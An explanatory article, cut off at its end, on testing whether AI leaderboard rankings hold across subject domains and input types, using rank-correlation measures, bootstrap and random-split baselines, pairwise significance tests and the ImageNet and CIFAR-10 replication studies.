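# Whether AI Leaderboard Rankings Hold Across Input Types and Subject Domains

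## What a leaderboard ranking is

An AI leaderboard is a table that ranks AI systems by their score on a shared test. The test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks first appeared in the late 1950s, and leaderboards now cover image recognition, translation, coding, medicine and many other uses. Most leaderboards reduce a system's results to one number, which doesn't show whether the ranking would be the same on the legal questions alone or on the questions in French.

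### From items to ranks

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and testing portions, a metric that scores the answers, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, in which a system must name the handwritten digit in a small greyscale image.

Each question or task in the test portion is an item. MMLU, a test of general knowledge for language models, has 14,042 multiple-choice items, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Any group of items from a benchmark is a subset, and a subset whose items share a subject, such as law or biology, is a domain.

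A leaderboard ranks systems by each system's aggregate score, which is usually the mean of its scores on all N items. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the mean is the share of correct answers.

Even a plain mean requires choosing weights. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts MMLU items in 56 subjects, ranging from 91 in college physics to 1,534 in professional law. In a mean over items, law therefore counts about 17 times as much as college physics. Averaging within each subject first, and then across subjects, gives the two equal weight. Both methods are defensible, and they can rank models differently based on the same answers.

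The last step is to sort the systems by score, which discards the size of the gaps between them. Suppose four systems score 90, 71, 70 and 69. They rank first through fourth, so the 19-point gap between first and second and the one-point gap between second and third both become a difference of one place. If the test had 100 items, second and third place would differ by a single question.

Real leaderboards have gaps just as uneven. On Arena, people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises with each win, and rises more for beating a strong opponent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives these ratings for six developers in March 2026:

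| Developer | Rating | Rank among the six | Lead over the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 1 | 8 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 1,494 | 3 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 4 | 32 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 5 | 25 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 6 | – |

Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of 8 points means voters would prefer the higher-rated model in about 51% of contests. The first-place model's 79-point lead over the sixth corresponds to about 61%.

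### Comparing two rankings

To test whether a ranking holds when the items change, an evaluator ranks the same systems once on each set of items and measures how well the two rankings agree. There are two standard measures of this agreement.

Kendall's τ (tau) works by counting pairs. Take four systems that finish in the order A, B, C, D on one set of items and A, C, B, D on another. Four systems make six pairs, and the two lists disagree about only one of them, B and C. The formula is

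τ = 1 − 2 × (disagreeing pairs ÷ all pairs),

which here gives 1 − 2 × (1/6), or about 0.67. Identical lists give 1 and exactly reversed lists give −1. A value of 0 means that the lists disagree on half of the pairs, as unrelated lists would on average.

Spearman's ρ (rho) is the correlation between the rank numbers. Without ties it equals 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and S is the sum of the squared changes in rank. In the same example B and C each move one place, so S is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Because ρ squares the changes, one large change lowers it more than several small ones that add up to the same number of places. If A drops from first to last and the others each move up a place, τ is 0 and ρ is −0.2.

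Neither measure depends on where in the list a swap happens. If A and B had swapped places instead of B and C, τ would still be 0.67 and ρ still 0.8, even though the leaderboard would have a new leader. An evaluator who cares about first place therefore has to check it separately. The size of the score gap doesn't matter either. A swap between systems scoring 71 and 70 lowers both measures as much as a swap between systems scoring 90 and 71.

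### Ways to divide a benchmark

An evaluator can split a benchmark in many ways, and each tests something different. Splitting by domain shows whether a system that leads overall also leads in law or chemistry. Splitting by input type keeps the task the same but varies the form of the material, such as short or long text, or photographs or diagrams. Splitting into random halves shows how much rankings can change by chance alone.

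*STRABLE* (2026) contains all of these for a single benchmark. It ranks 445 pipelines, each a method for predicting one column of a table from the others, on 108 real-world tables that mix numbers with text. Rankings on two separate random sets of 54 tables agreed at a τ of about 0.86, which means that 7% of pairs changed order. When the tables were grouped by field of application, most fields gave an order about as close to the overall one as a random subset of the same size would. Food was the exception, with a τ of 0.27, though it had only six tables. Input type changed the ranking most. Between the third of tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, τ was about 0.09, so the order on short text barely predicted the order on long text. Thirds are noisier than halves because they contain fewer tables, but that accounts for little of the drop.

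Splitting test items by difficulty is less straightforward, because someone has to decide which ones are hard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the answers of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science. According to NIST's *New Report*, those estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Splitting by the writers' labels may therefore not separate the questions that are easy for models from those that are hard for them.

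*Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) compared how well models add log statements in six programming languages. Log statements are lines of code that record what a program is doing. The average ρ between the six rankings was 0.912. The same two models ranked highest in every language, but the order below them varied.

### Three questions about one ranking

Suppose system A ranks above system B on a leaderboard. A reader might doubt this result in three ways, and evidence that settles one doubt may be irrelevant to another.

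A might not lead on new items of the same kind. A benchmark's items are normally a sample of the many its makers could have written, and A may have done better on this sample by luck. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the technical publication behind the NIST results, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

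The usual tool here is the bootstrap. It treats the existing items as a stand-in for the wider population and draws new tests from them with replacement, so some items can appear more than once and others not at all. For example, suppose A gets items 1 to 4 right on a five-item test and B gets items 3 to 5 right, so A leads by 4 to 3. If a redraw consists of items 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, B leads by 4 to 3. Over all possible redraws, A leads 62% of the time, trails 19% of the time, and ties the rest of the time, which is weak support for calling A the better system.

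A ranking can be much more certain when there are more items or a wider gap in scores. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of problems from materials research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first among five general-purpose models in 97% of 10,000 redraws. Rankings were less certain in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which reports a contest between systems that detect false statements by image-reading models. They were most certain for Chinese, but even there the 95% interval for one leading team ran from first place to seventh.

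The bootstrap only reuses old items, so a stricter check is to score the systems on items that were not in the original comparison. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) did this for very small tests picked from larger ones. Small tests picked from a whole benchmark predicted which of two models was better almost as well on unseen items as on the original ones. Those picked from a single subtask did slightly worse.

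A second doubt is that a ranking can depend on the test's mix of subjects. Suppose system A scores 80 in law and 60 in biology, while system B scores 65 in law and 72 in biology. With equal numbers of items from each subject, A leads by 70 to 68.5. If only 30% of the items are legal, B leads by 69.9 to 66, even though neither system's answers have changed. B leads whenever law makes up less than about 44% of the test. But a system that scores higher in every subject leads under any mix.

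One can also choose the weights to suit a purpose. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) reweighted the items of existing benchmarks so that the resulting order matched given preferences between models. Using 4,576 language models and six benchmarks, they found that the new weights could also rank models that were not used to set them.

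The remaining doubt is about domains that the benchmark lacks, where there are no items to redraw or reweight. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets, distinguishes two ways that test data can differ from training data. In one, the same groups appear in both but in different proportions, as with online comments that mention various demographic groups. In the other, the test data comes from groups that were absent from training, as when a tumour detector trained on tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from a different one. *WILDS* is about how well systems learn, not how they rank, but the same distinction applies to rankings. A benchmark with law and biology items gives direct evidence about other mixtures of law and biology, but only weak evidence about accounting.

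Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that adding more domains broadens the indirect evidence but does not make it direct. High marks in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit the hypothesis that a system has general ability, but they also fit narrower hypotheses, such as that it does well on familiar question formats or on short tasks that need no outside tools. These hypotheses predict the same results on every item in the test and different results outside it, so a longer list of domains does not by itself distinguish them.

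### Who relies on the order

Buyers have the most direct interest in rank because they usually want one system. A firm that wants a language model to summarize sales reports can choose among hundreds, and MIT's *Study* (2026) notes that companies often use ranking platforms to narrow the field. Good average agreement between rankings is of little use to them if the top model is wrong for their work. *CoEval* (2026) ranked six models in clinical reasoning, legal analysis, code explanation and mathematical word problems. Gemini Flash led when the four domains were pooled, but it came first only in legal analysis. GPT-4o mini came first in clinical reasoning and code explanation, and Claude 3.5 Haiku came first in mathematics. GPT-4o mini's lead in code explanation was uncertain, since it stayed first in only 60% of bootstrap redraws.

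Researchers use rankings to decide which ideas to keep. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best existing result on a benchmark. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, on the grounds that the order of models often carries over from one dataset to another, while scores rarely do.

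Governments follow the comparisons too. Stanford HAI reports that US and Chinese models have swapped places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025, and it interprets this as a sign that the gap between the two countries has effectively closed. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that compares models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Rank is often the wrong measure for a regulator, though. To decide whether a system is accurate enough for use in a hospital, a regulator needs to compare its score with a required standard, which even the best system available may not meet.

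### Stable order and good performance

A ranking can be stable even when every system on it performs badly. The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 invited researchers to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds from long-running survey data, and it drew 160 models. A score of 1 was perfect, and 0 was no better than guessing the average. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the best score was 0.23 for predicting material hardship and 0.03 for a lay-off. A leaderboard of those results would still have a first place. *FrontierMat* has a very secure leader, but it includes 129 problems that none of the five general-purpose models solved.

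Scores can also change a lot without changing the ranking. Three systems that score 95, 94 and 93 rank in the same order as they would with scores of 40, 25 and 10. For this reason, *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can construct benchmarks, checks the order that a new benchmark produces separately from the level and spread of its scores.

A system can score consistently across conditions and still be unsafe. Reynolds constructs a case in which a system's score on each of 100 items is the same under two conditions, but ten of the items carry a high risk of serious error in both. Every measure of change is zero despite those ten high-risk items.

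## How to test a ranking on parts of a benchmark

To find out whether a ranking holds across subjects or input types, an evaluator needs only the leaderboard's underlying record of which items each system got right. Comparing the rankings is easier than interpreting the differences, because some closely matched systems will change order between any two parts of a test, even if the parts don't differ in any way that matters.

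An invented example will run through the whole procedure. Five systems answer 400 questions, 200 in history and 200 in chemistry, and get these percentages right:

| System | History | Chemistry | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| B | 78 | 70 | 74 |
| C | 74 | 73 | 73.5 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| E | 52 | 50 | 51 |

A comes first in both subjects and E comes last in both, but B, C and D finish in opposite orders.

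### Fix the split in advance

The evaluator should choose the parts before looking at any rankings. Items usually carry several labels, such as subject, length, source and language, and each label allows another split. If an evaluator tries 20 splits that make no real difference and flags any result that would arise by chance at most 5% of the time, they will flag one of the 20 on average.

*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) has a mild version of this problem. It had ten language models describe creatures from another planet. Three judge models marked ten features of each creature, such as how it moves or reproduces, as Earth-like or as a departure, and the creature's score was its number of departures. When the researchers ranked the models on one feature at a time, metabolism alone gave nearly the same order as all ten features (ρ = 0.95). They had set a threshold of 0.9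 in advance but had no prior reason to pick metabolism out of the ten. They warn that the match may not hold for other models.

The best way to choose a split is by how people will use the systems. *Beyond IID* (2026), which compares models that make predictions from tables, gives fraud detection as an example. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens should test on transactions that came after the ones the model learned from. The data are the same in both cases, but a random sample would overstate how well some models would work for the bank.

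A split should also change one thing at a time. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that collects test items on a given topic from more than 20 benchmark suites. In one comparison of different formats on the same topic, the top models on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism could drop nearly to the bottom on text-completion items. Many benchmarks make it hard to separate subject from format. If all the law questions are multiple choice and all the biology questions need a written answer, a split by subject is also a split by format, and either could explain a change in the ranking.

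### Compare parts that share no items

Once the systems have a rank in each part, the evaluator compares the parts with one another (in the example, history with chemistry) rather than with the overall ranking. Leave-one-domain-out, which removes one part at a time and checks whether the overall ranking changes, is popular but almost always gives reassuring results. With ten domains of equal size, each reduced ranking uses 90% of the full ranking's items, so the two would look alike even if the domains had little in common.

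Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen removed each of the ten features in turn, and the new rankings correlated with the original at a ρ between 0.93 and 1.00. They conclude that the ranking doesn't depend on any single feature, but add that high values are to be expected when the two scores share nine features.

A leave-one-out correlation of 0.95 is about what ten unrelated features would produce. Suppose models' scores on the ten features are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. The total of any k features would still correlate with the total of all ten at √(k/10), which is about 0.95 for nine features.

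The researchers also tried every possible subset of the features, which makes it possible to set their results beside that benchmark of unrelated features:

| Features kept | Median ρ with the full ranking | Correlation if features were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column is a correlation between scores, and the matching rank correlations would be slightly lower. The observed values are higher throughout, so the features clearly have something in common, but the difference is large for small subsets and close to zero for subsets of nine. Rankings from two single features, which share no marks, agreed with a mean ρ of only 0.34. Judging by the leave-one-out result alone, a reader would have thought the features were nearly interchangeable.

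Leave-one-out is more informative when the ranking changes. If A loses first place without the chemistry questions, its lead depended on them. The evaluator learns rather little if A stays first.

*STRABLE*, the benchmark of 108 tables described earlier, has a better design. It estimates how stable its ranking is by repeatedly drawing two non-overlapping sets of tables and comparing the rankings they produce. Each set can contain at most half of the benchmark, so *STRABLE* fits a curve to the results for these smaller sets and extends it to the full size. It estimates that the rankings from two separate benchmarks of 108 tables would agree at a τ of about 0.90.

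If anything, this method overstates the error in a ranking. Chance affects both samples, so their rankings differ from each other more than either differs from the ideal ranking that an unlimited supply of tables would give. For very large benchmarks, the disagreement between samples is twice the disagreement with the ideal ranking. For a benchmark like this one, where most of the disagreement comes from near-ties, the paper gives a factor of √2, or about 1.41. This implies a τ of about 0.93 between the 108-table ranking and the ideal one.

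The calculation assumes that the tables are independent draws from one population. They come from only 33 sources, and tables from the same source probably resemble each other, so the true figure could be lower.

### Record three numbers

For each comparison, the evaluator should record Kendall's τ, the largest change in rank, and top-1 retention, which is the share of parts in which the overall leader still ranks first.

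The five systems in the example form ten pairs, and three of those pairs (B and C, B and D, and C and D) are ordered differently in the two subjects. So τ is 1 − 2 × (3/10), or 0.4. Top-1 retention is two out of two. The largest move is two places, since B drops from second in history to fourth in chemistry and D rises from fourth to second.

These measures can lead to different conclusions. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen used six prompts, which amounts to a split by input type. Ministral 3 14B, a small open-weight model, had the highest overall score by more than a point on a ten-point scale, but it came first under only three of the six prompts, so top-1 retention was 50%. When the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, Ministral fell eight places to ninth out of ten. The fall was not just noise, even though every model scored at least 8.68 under that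 prompt. Ministral scored 1.13 points below the leader, and the published spread of scores implies a standard error of about 0.13, which is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would cause.

The evaluator should also report any missing results and how the benchmark scored them. *Beyond IID* reports that foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance, do well on datasets with up to 100,000 rows but lose to older methods on larger ones. Two of its three foundation models didn't run on the larger datasets, so the benchmark gave them the scores of a random forest (a standard older method) with default settings. That may be a fair way to treat a model that can't handle the data, but it means that part of the drop in rank comes from the substituted scores.

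### Giving more weight to the top

Because τ only counts disagreeing pairs, a swap at the top of the list lowers τ no more than one at the bottom. Search engine researchers noticed this problem long ago, because they rank both documents and the systems that find them, and care mostly about the best ones. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, give an example with eight systems whose true order is 1 to 8. One evaluation method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Both rankings have a τ of 0.64, even though the first scrambles the best four systems and the second scrambles the worst four.

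They found the same thing in real data from TREC, a long-running series of search trials. A low-effort way of judging the systems gave a ranking with a τ of 0.73 against the full evaluation. τ was 0.96 among the ten worst systems but −0.38 among the ten best, which means the method ranked the best systems closer to reverse order than to the right one. A more thorough version had an overall τ of 0.898, just below the 0.9 at which many researchers in the field considered two rankings effectively equivalent, but its τ among the ten best systems was 0.16.

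Their alternative, τ-AP, goes down the list and asks of each system what fraction of the systems above it belong there. If C(i) is the number of systems that are correctly above the one in place i, and N is the number of systems, then

τ-AP = (2 ÷ (N − 1)) × [the sum of C(i) ÷ (i − 1) for places 2 to N] − 1.

Dividing by i − 1 gives the top of the ranking more weight. A single mistake removes the entire contribution of second place, which has only one system above it, but only a seventh of the contribution of eighth place, which has seven. In the eight-system example, τ-AP is 0.24 for the method that scrambles the best four systems and 0.77 for the one that scrambles the worst four. If mistakes are spread evenly along the list, τ-AP and τ are equal on average, so an evaluator can compute both and read a τ-AP below τ as a sign that mistakes are concentrated near the top.

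*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduces another measure, rank-biased overlap, designed for lists that are incomplete or share only some members, such as two leaderboards that tested different sets of models. It calculates the share of models that the lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then takes a weighted average of those shares. The weight at depth d is (1 − p) × p^(d−1), where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator picks (*Extracting Backbones in Weighted Modular Complex Networks*, 2020). A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places.

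The table below compares the order A, B, C, D, E with three other orders, each of which puts three neighbouring systems in reverse. The middle row is the worked example.

| Places reversed | Second order | τ | τ-AP | Overlap, p = 0.5 | Overlap, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | C B A D E | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 2 to 4 | A D C B E | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 3 to 5 | A B E D C | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

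The last two columns show the weakness of rank-biased overlap. At p = 0.9, most of the weight falls at depths beyond five, where two lists of the same five models agree completely, so a new leader barely changes the score. An evaluator who uses this measure has to choose both p and the split in advance and report them. For short leaderboards, τ-AP seems safer because it has no parameter to set.

The test also needs a rule for ties, which are common when a part has few items. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) notes that people using the original measure had to break ties at random or by an arbitrary attribute, such as a document's identification number. It shows that handling ties properly can change the result substantially.

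*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) also describes the opposite mismatch, in which two lists have almost identical top entries but a quite low τ. This will often happen on leaderboards where the first-place model has a clear lead and those in the middle have similar scores.

### Compare with a random split

A τ of 0.4 between history and chemistry is evidence of a subject effect only if random splits of the same questions usually give a higher τ. To build this random-split baseline, the evaluator shuffles all 400 questions, divides them into two sets of 200, ranks the systems on each set and calculates τ between the two rankings. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of τ values to expect when questions are split without regard to subject.

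In the example, the average τ is about 0.6 if any two of the top four systems disagree on 20% of the questions. Seven of the ten pairs involve A or E and almost never change order. The other three pairs are among B, C and D, which are within 1.5 points of each other overall, so a random half of the questions can easily put them in any order. Roughly one random split in five gives a τ of 0.4 or less. On this evidence alone, the evaluator has no reason to think that subject matters.

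The random sets must be the same size as the real parts, because smaller parts give noisier rankings. *STRABLE* does this for each of its eight fields of application. For a field with ten tables, it drew 200 random sets of ten, compared each set's ranking with the full ranking, and marked the range that held 95% of the results. Each field shares data with the full benchmark, but the random sets share just as much, so the overlap cancels out.

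Every field except food fell within its random range, though education, with a τ of 0.54, was on the edge. The paper's conclusion that the ranking is largely independent of field is a bit strong for the smaller fields. Social data has only four tables and commerce has five, so their random ranges are very wide, and a field that small could have its own distinct ranking and still fall inside the range.

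The same baseline helps with a search through many splits. *STRABLE* compared rankings on the bottom and top thirds of its tables for each of six text measures, to find which measure changed the ranking most. Splitting by the number of words per cell gave the lowest agreement, the τ of 0.09 mentioned earlier, followed by the number of distinct values in a column at 0.15. Three measures of the kind of text gave values between 0.33 and 0.36. Picking the lowest of six exaggerates the effect only slightly, because the paper's figures imply that even two random sets of 27 tables, fewer than the 36 in each third, would agree at about 0.81.

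The kind of text in the tables is also a plausible cause of the change in ranking. On tables made up mostly of categories, names or codes, the ten best methods were much the same as in the overall ranking. Methods that use large language models to read the text moved into the top ten on the five tables made up mostly of free text.

The baseline for this kind of test is easy to get slightly wrong. Diddee and colleagues tested eight models on an established benchmark for a topic and on items their search tool had found for the same topic. Because the tool found few items, they drew random subsets of that size from the established benchmark and measured how well the model rankings on each subset agreed with those on the full benchmark. They then measured how far agreement fell when they used the found items instead. But the baseline compares a small set with a large one that contains it, while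 the test compares two separate small sets, which would agree less even if the items were equivalent. As an extra check, the researchers also calculated agreement between subsets of equal size, which is the fairer baseline. In some cases the ranking reversed outright, which this problem is unlikely to explain.

Some papers use a different baseline, made by shuffling the names of the models, which shows how well two unrelated rankings would agree. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen used it after rewording one of their prompts five times and comparing the rankings from all six versions. With ten models, unrelated rankings can reach a ρ of about 0.65 by luck, and 23 of their 30 comparisons exceeded that. This shows that the rankings are related, as most people would expect, but not that wording has little effect on them. Only one of the 15 pairs of wordings reached the threshold of 0.9 that the researchers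 had set beforehand. They point out that each new wording had only ten descriptions per model, so noise may explain some of the disagreement. Comparing two batches of ten from the same wording would have shown how much noise contributed.

### Scores and ranks under the same test

In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) used random samples to compare how much a test's contents affect scores and how much they affect ranks. They took results from 125 models on SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, and ten models on MNLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another. They sorted the items by each of six features, such as length, and cut each sorted list into ten equal slices. For comparison, they drew 200 random samples, each containing a tenth of the items.

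The table shows the share of scores and the share of rankings that differed from the random samples by more than chance would explain. If a feature made no difference, each share would be about 5%.

| Feature | SQuAD scores | SQuAD rankings | MNLI scores | MNLI rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 92% | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Discriminability | 91% | 70% | 88% | 40% |
| Ambiguity | 68% | 30% | 68% | 0% |
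| Label noise | 66% | 90% | 87% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 33% | 10% | 17% | 0% |
| Length | 22% | 20% | 31% | 0% |

Discriminability measures how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, label noise measures how much the human annotators disagreed, and perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

In 11 of the 12 comparisons, scores changed more often than rankings. A slice of hard questions can lower every model's score by a similar amount without changing their order. The exception was label noise on SQuAD, where nine of the ten slices changed the ranking. When annotators disagree about the right answer, a model's score depends partly on whose answer it matches, so the better model may not score higher.

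The ranking columns are hard to compare across the two tests for two reasons. First, the tests used different numbers of models. Kovatchev and Lease suggest that rankings on MNLI were more robust because there were only ten models. But ten models form 45 pairs and 125 models form 7,750, so the MNLI test would also have missed changes that the SQuAD test could detect. Second, discriminability has to be calculated from models' answers. A slice of items that barely separate strong models from weak ones will produce a jumbled ranking almost by definition, so the 70% in that row is weak evidence of real differences in content. Splitting by length or subject doesn't have this problem.

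The study also found two models with the same overall score on SQuAD, about 90, even though one did better on easy questions and the other on hard ones.

### Test the pairs

In the worked example, the random-split baseline gave no cause for concern. But τ counts swaps regardless of size, so it can miss a large change in a single pair. The next step is to check whether the gap between two systems differs from one part to the other. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction.

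B leads D by 8 points in history and trails by 5 in chemistry, so the gap changes by 13 points. To judge whether that is a lot, the evaluator needs the standard error of each gap. Because both systems answered the same questions, only the questions where one was right and the other wrong affect the gap. Suppose, as before, that this happens on 20% of the questions. In history, B would be the only one right on 14% and D the only one right on 6%, which gives the 8-point lead. With q as the share of questions on which the systems differ, g as the gap and n as the number of questions, the standard error is

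√((q − g²) ÷ n) = √((0.20 − 0.08²) ÷ 200) = 0.031,

or 3.1 points. It is also about 3.1 in chemistry. Treating the two systems as if they had answered different questions would have given about 4.4 points in history and made real differences harder to see.

Combining the two standard errors gives a standard error of √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points, for the change in the gap. Dividing the 13-point change by this gives z ≈ 2.9. Chance alone would produce a change at least this large about three times in a thousand. Shuffling the questions between the two subjects and counting how often the gap changes by at least 13 points would give nearly the same answer without the formula.

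But there are ten pairs, and the evaluator chose B and D after seeing that their gap changed the most. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs, so each pair has to reach 0.5%, or a z of about 2.8. B and D just pass. The gap between B and C changes by 7 points (z ≈ 1.6) and the gap between C and D by 6 (z ≈ 1.3), so neither swap is statistically significant. No remaining pair has a z above about 1.7.

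This result would have failed the test if B and D had differed on 30% of the questions rather than 20%, because the standard error would have been 5.4 points and z only 2.4. An evaluator should therefore count the disagreements rather than assume a rate.

The test shows that B's advantage over D depends on the subject, but it doesn't show that D is better at chemistry, because D's 5-point lead there is only 1.6 standard errors. The two might be equally good at chemistry. To conclude that the order reverses, the evaluator would need a clear lead for B in one subject and a clear lead for D in another, and 200 questions per subject aren't enough for that here.

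Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the significance threshold much stricter on a large leaderboard. The 445 methods in *STRABLE* form 98,790 pairs, and the difference within each pair would need a z of about 5 to be significant. An evaluator who cares only about first place does better to say so in advance and test the leader against the 444 others, which lowers the required z to about 3.9. Testing the leader against only a few named rivals lowers it further.

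An evaluator who checks only the runner-up may miss the rival most likely to overtake the leader. *STRABLE* gives a hypothetical case with two rivals. One is 5 points behind the leader on average and does well and badly on the same tables. The other is 20 points behind, but its gap to the leader varies five times as much from table to table. Dividing each gap by its variability gives 5 for the first rival and 4 for the other, so the rival 20 points behind is more likely to come out ahead on a new set of tables.

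### Report a range of ranks

The last step is to replace each rank with the range of ranks that the data allow. One way to find a system's range is to count how many others are clearly better and how many are clearly worse. In a field of five, a system with one clearly better competitor and one clearly worse could rank second, third or fourth.

In history, A leads B by 12 points, or 3.9 standard errors. In chemistry, A leads D by 13 points, or 4.3. Both are well above the corrected threshold of 2.8, so A is first in both subjects. E is at least 18 points behind everyone else. Even if E's mistakes had nothing to do with the others' mistakes, which would make the standard error larger than it probably is, that gap would be 3.7 standard errors, so E is last. B, C and D can't be separated in either subject:

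| System | Rank in history | Rank in chemistry | Range in both subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2–4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2–4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2–4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rankings for the two subjects have a τ of only 0.4, but the ranges are the same for both. B, C and D form a tier, a group whose order can't be determined from the data. A fuller report could add the probability that each system holds each rank. The evaluator should report the change in the gap between B and D separately, because the ranges don't show it and someone choosing between those two for chemistry would want to know.

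First place is often the easiest part of a ranking to settle. *STRABLE* includes a proof that, under its model of the noise, guaranteeing the leader takes no more tables than guaranteeing the full order. The full order depends on the hardest pair to separate, which may be two systems in the middle that no one would choose. In the example, B and C are half a point apart overall. At the same rate of disagreement, that gap would need about 30,000 questions to reach even two standard errors, while A's lead was clear after 200.

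## ImageNet and language benchmarks compared with other data

The best evidence that model rankings can hold on new data comes from image recognition. When researchers retested models from old leaderboards on newly built datasets, scores fell sharply but the order of the models barely changed. Language model rankings are less consistent across benchmarks, although much of the disagreement disappears when every model gets the same extra training before the test.

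### Rebuilding two image tests

ImageNet tests whether a model can assign a photograph to the correct category out of 1,000. Most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. CIFAR-10 is a smaller test, with 10,000 tiny pictures in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same images for almost ten years. Newer models might therefore have become good at those particular images and not at recognizing objects in general. If so, the models would rank in a very different order on new images from the same source.

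Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. CIFAR-10's pictures come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under about 75,000 nouns. The team traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its noun and listed the 25 most common nouns in each class. The mix of nouns mattered because some are unexpectedly common (the top noun for airplanes is "stealth bomber"). One researcher picked about 9,000 new candidates, and a second removed the unclear ones. The team then drew about 2,000 pictures with nearly the same mix of nouns as the original, leaving out near-duplicates.

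For ImageNet, the team searched Flickr, which had supplied nearly all the validation images, mostly for pictures from the period just after the original collection ended. The search gave 208,145 candidates. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed a named object, with at least ten workers judging each picture. The grids also included some of the old validation images, to measure how often the same workers ticked those. The team chose ten new images per class, matching the spread of tick rates among the old images, then checked all 10,000 by eye and replaced the bad ones over 33 rounds. They ran no models on the new images until both sets were finished.

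The full results allow all the checks from the previous section:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 34 | 67 |
| Leader's accuracy, old test | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| Same model's accuracy, new test | 95.5% | 72.2% |
| Drop for most models | 3–15 points | 11–14 points |
| Pairs that changed order | 25 of 561 | 39 of 2,211 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Neighbours that changed order | 9 of 33 | 18 of 66 |
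| Largest change in rank | 4 places | 5 places |
| Old leader's new rank | 1 | 3 |

The researchers estimate that the drop on ImageNet is equivalent to about five years of progress. Yet fewer than 2% of model pairs changed order. The swaps were concentrated among closely ranked models. On both tests, 27% of adjacent models in the ranking traded places. Every pair that changed order had been within about 0.8 points on the old test.

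ImageNet's change of leader means very little. The top four entries were two designs, NASNet and PNASNet, each in two software versions. They scored between 82.5% and 82.9% on the original images, and 72.1% or 72.2% on the new ones. Every other model was more than a percentage point behind them both times, so the top four stayed the same. Ranks can move further where scores are closer together. When models were allowed five guesses per image, as in the original ImageNet contest, ResNet-152 rose from 22nd to 14th on the new images by passing eight models that had been at most 0.6 points ahead.

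### How scores can fall without changing the order

The drops are too large to be chance, because a test of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. Tuning to the old images is also a poor explanation. If newer models had mostly learned the quirks of the old test, they should have lost the most on the new one, but they lost less than older models. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet to about 1.1. Recht and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a kind of overfitting that made every model's accuracy drop by the same amount.

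Their leading explanation is that the new images are slightly harder, because of small differences in how people selected them. To see how much selection matters, they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates and changed only the tick rate that an image needed:

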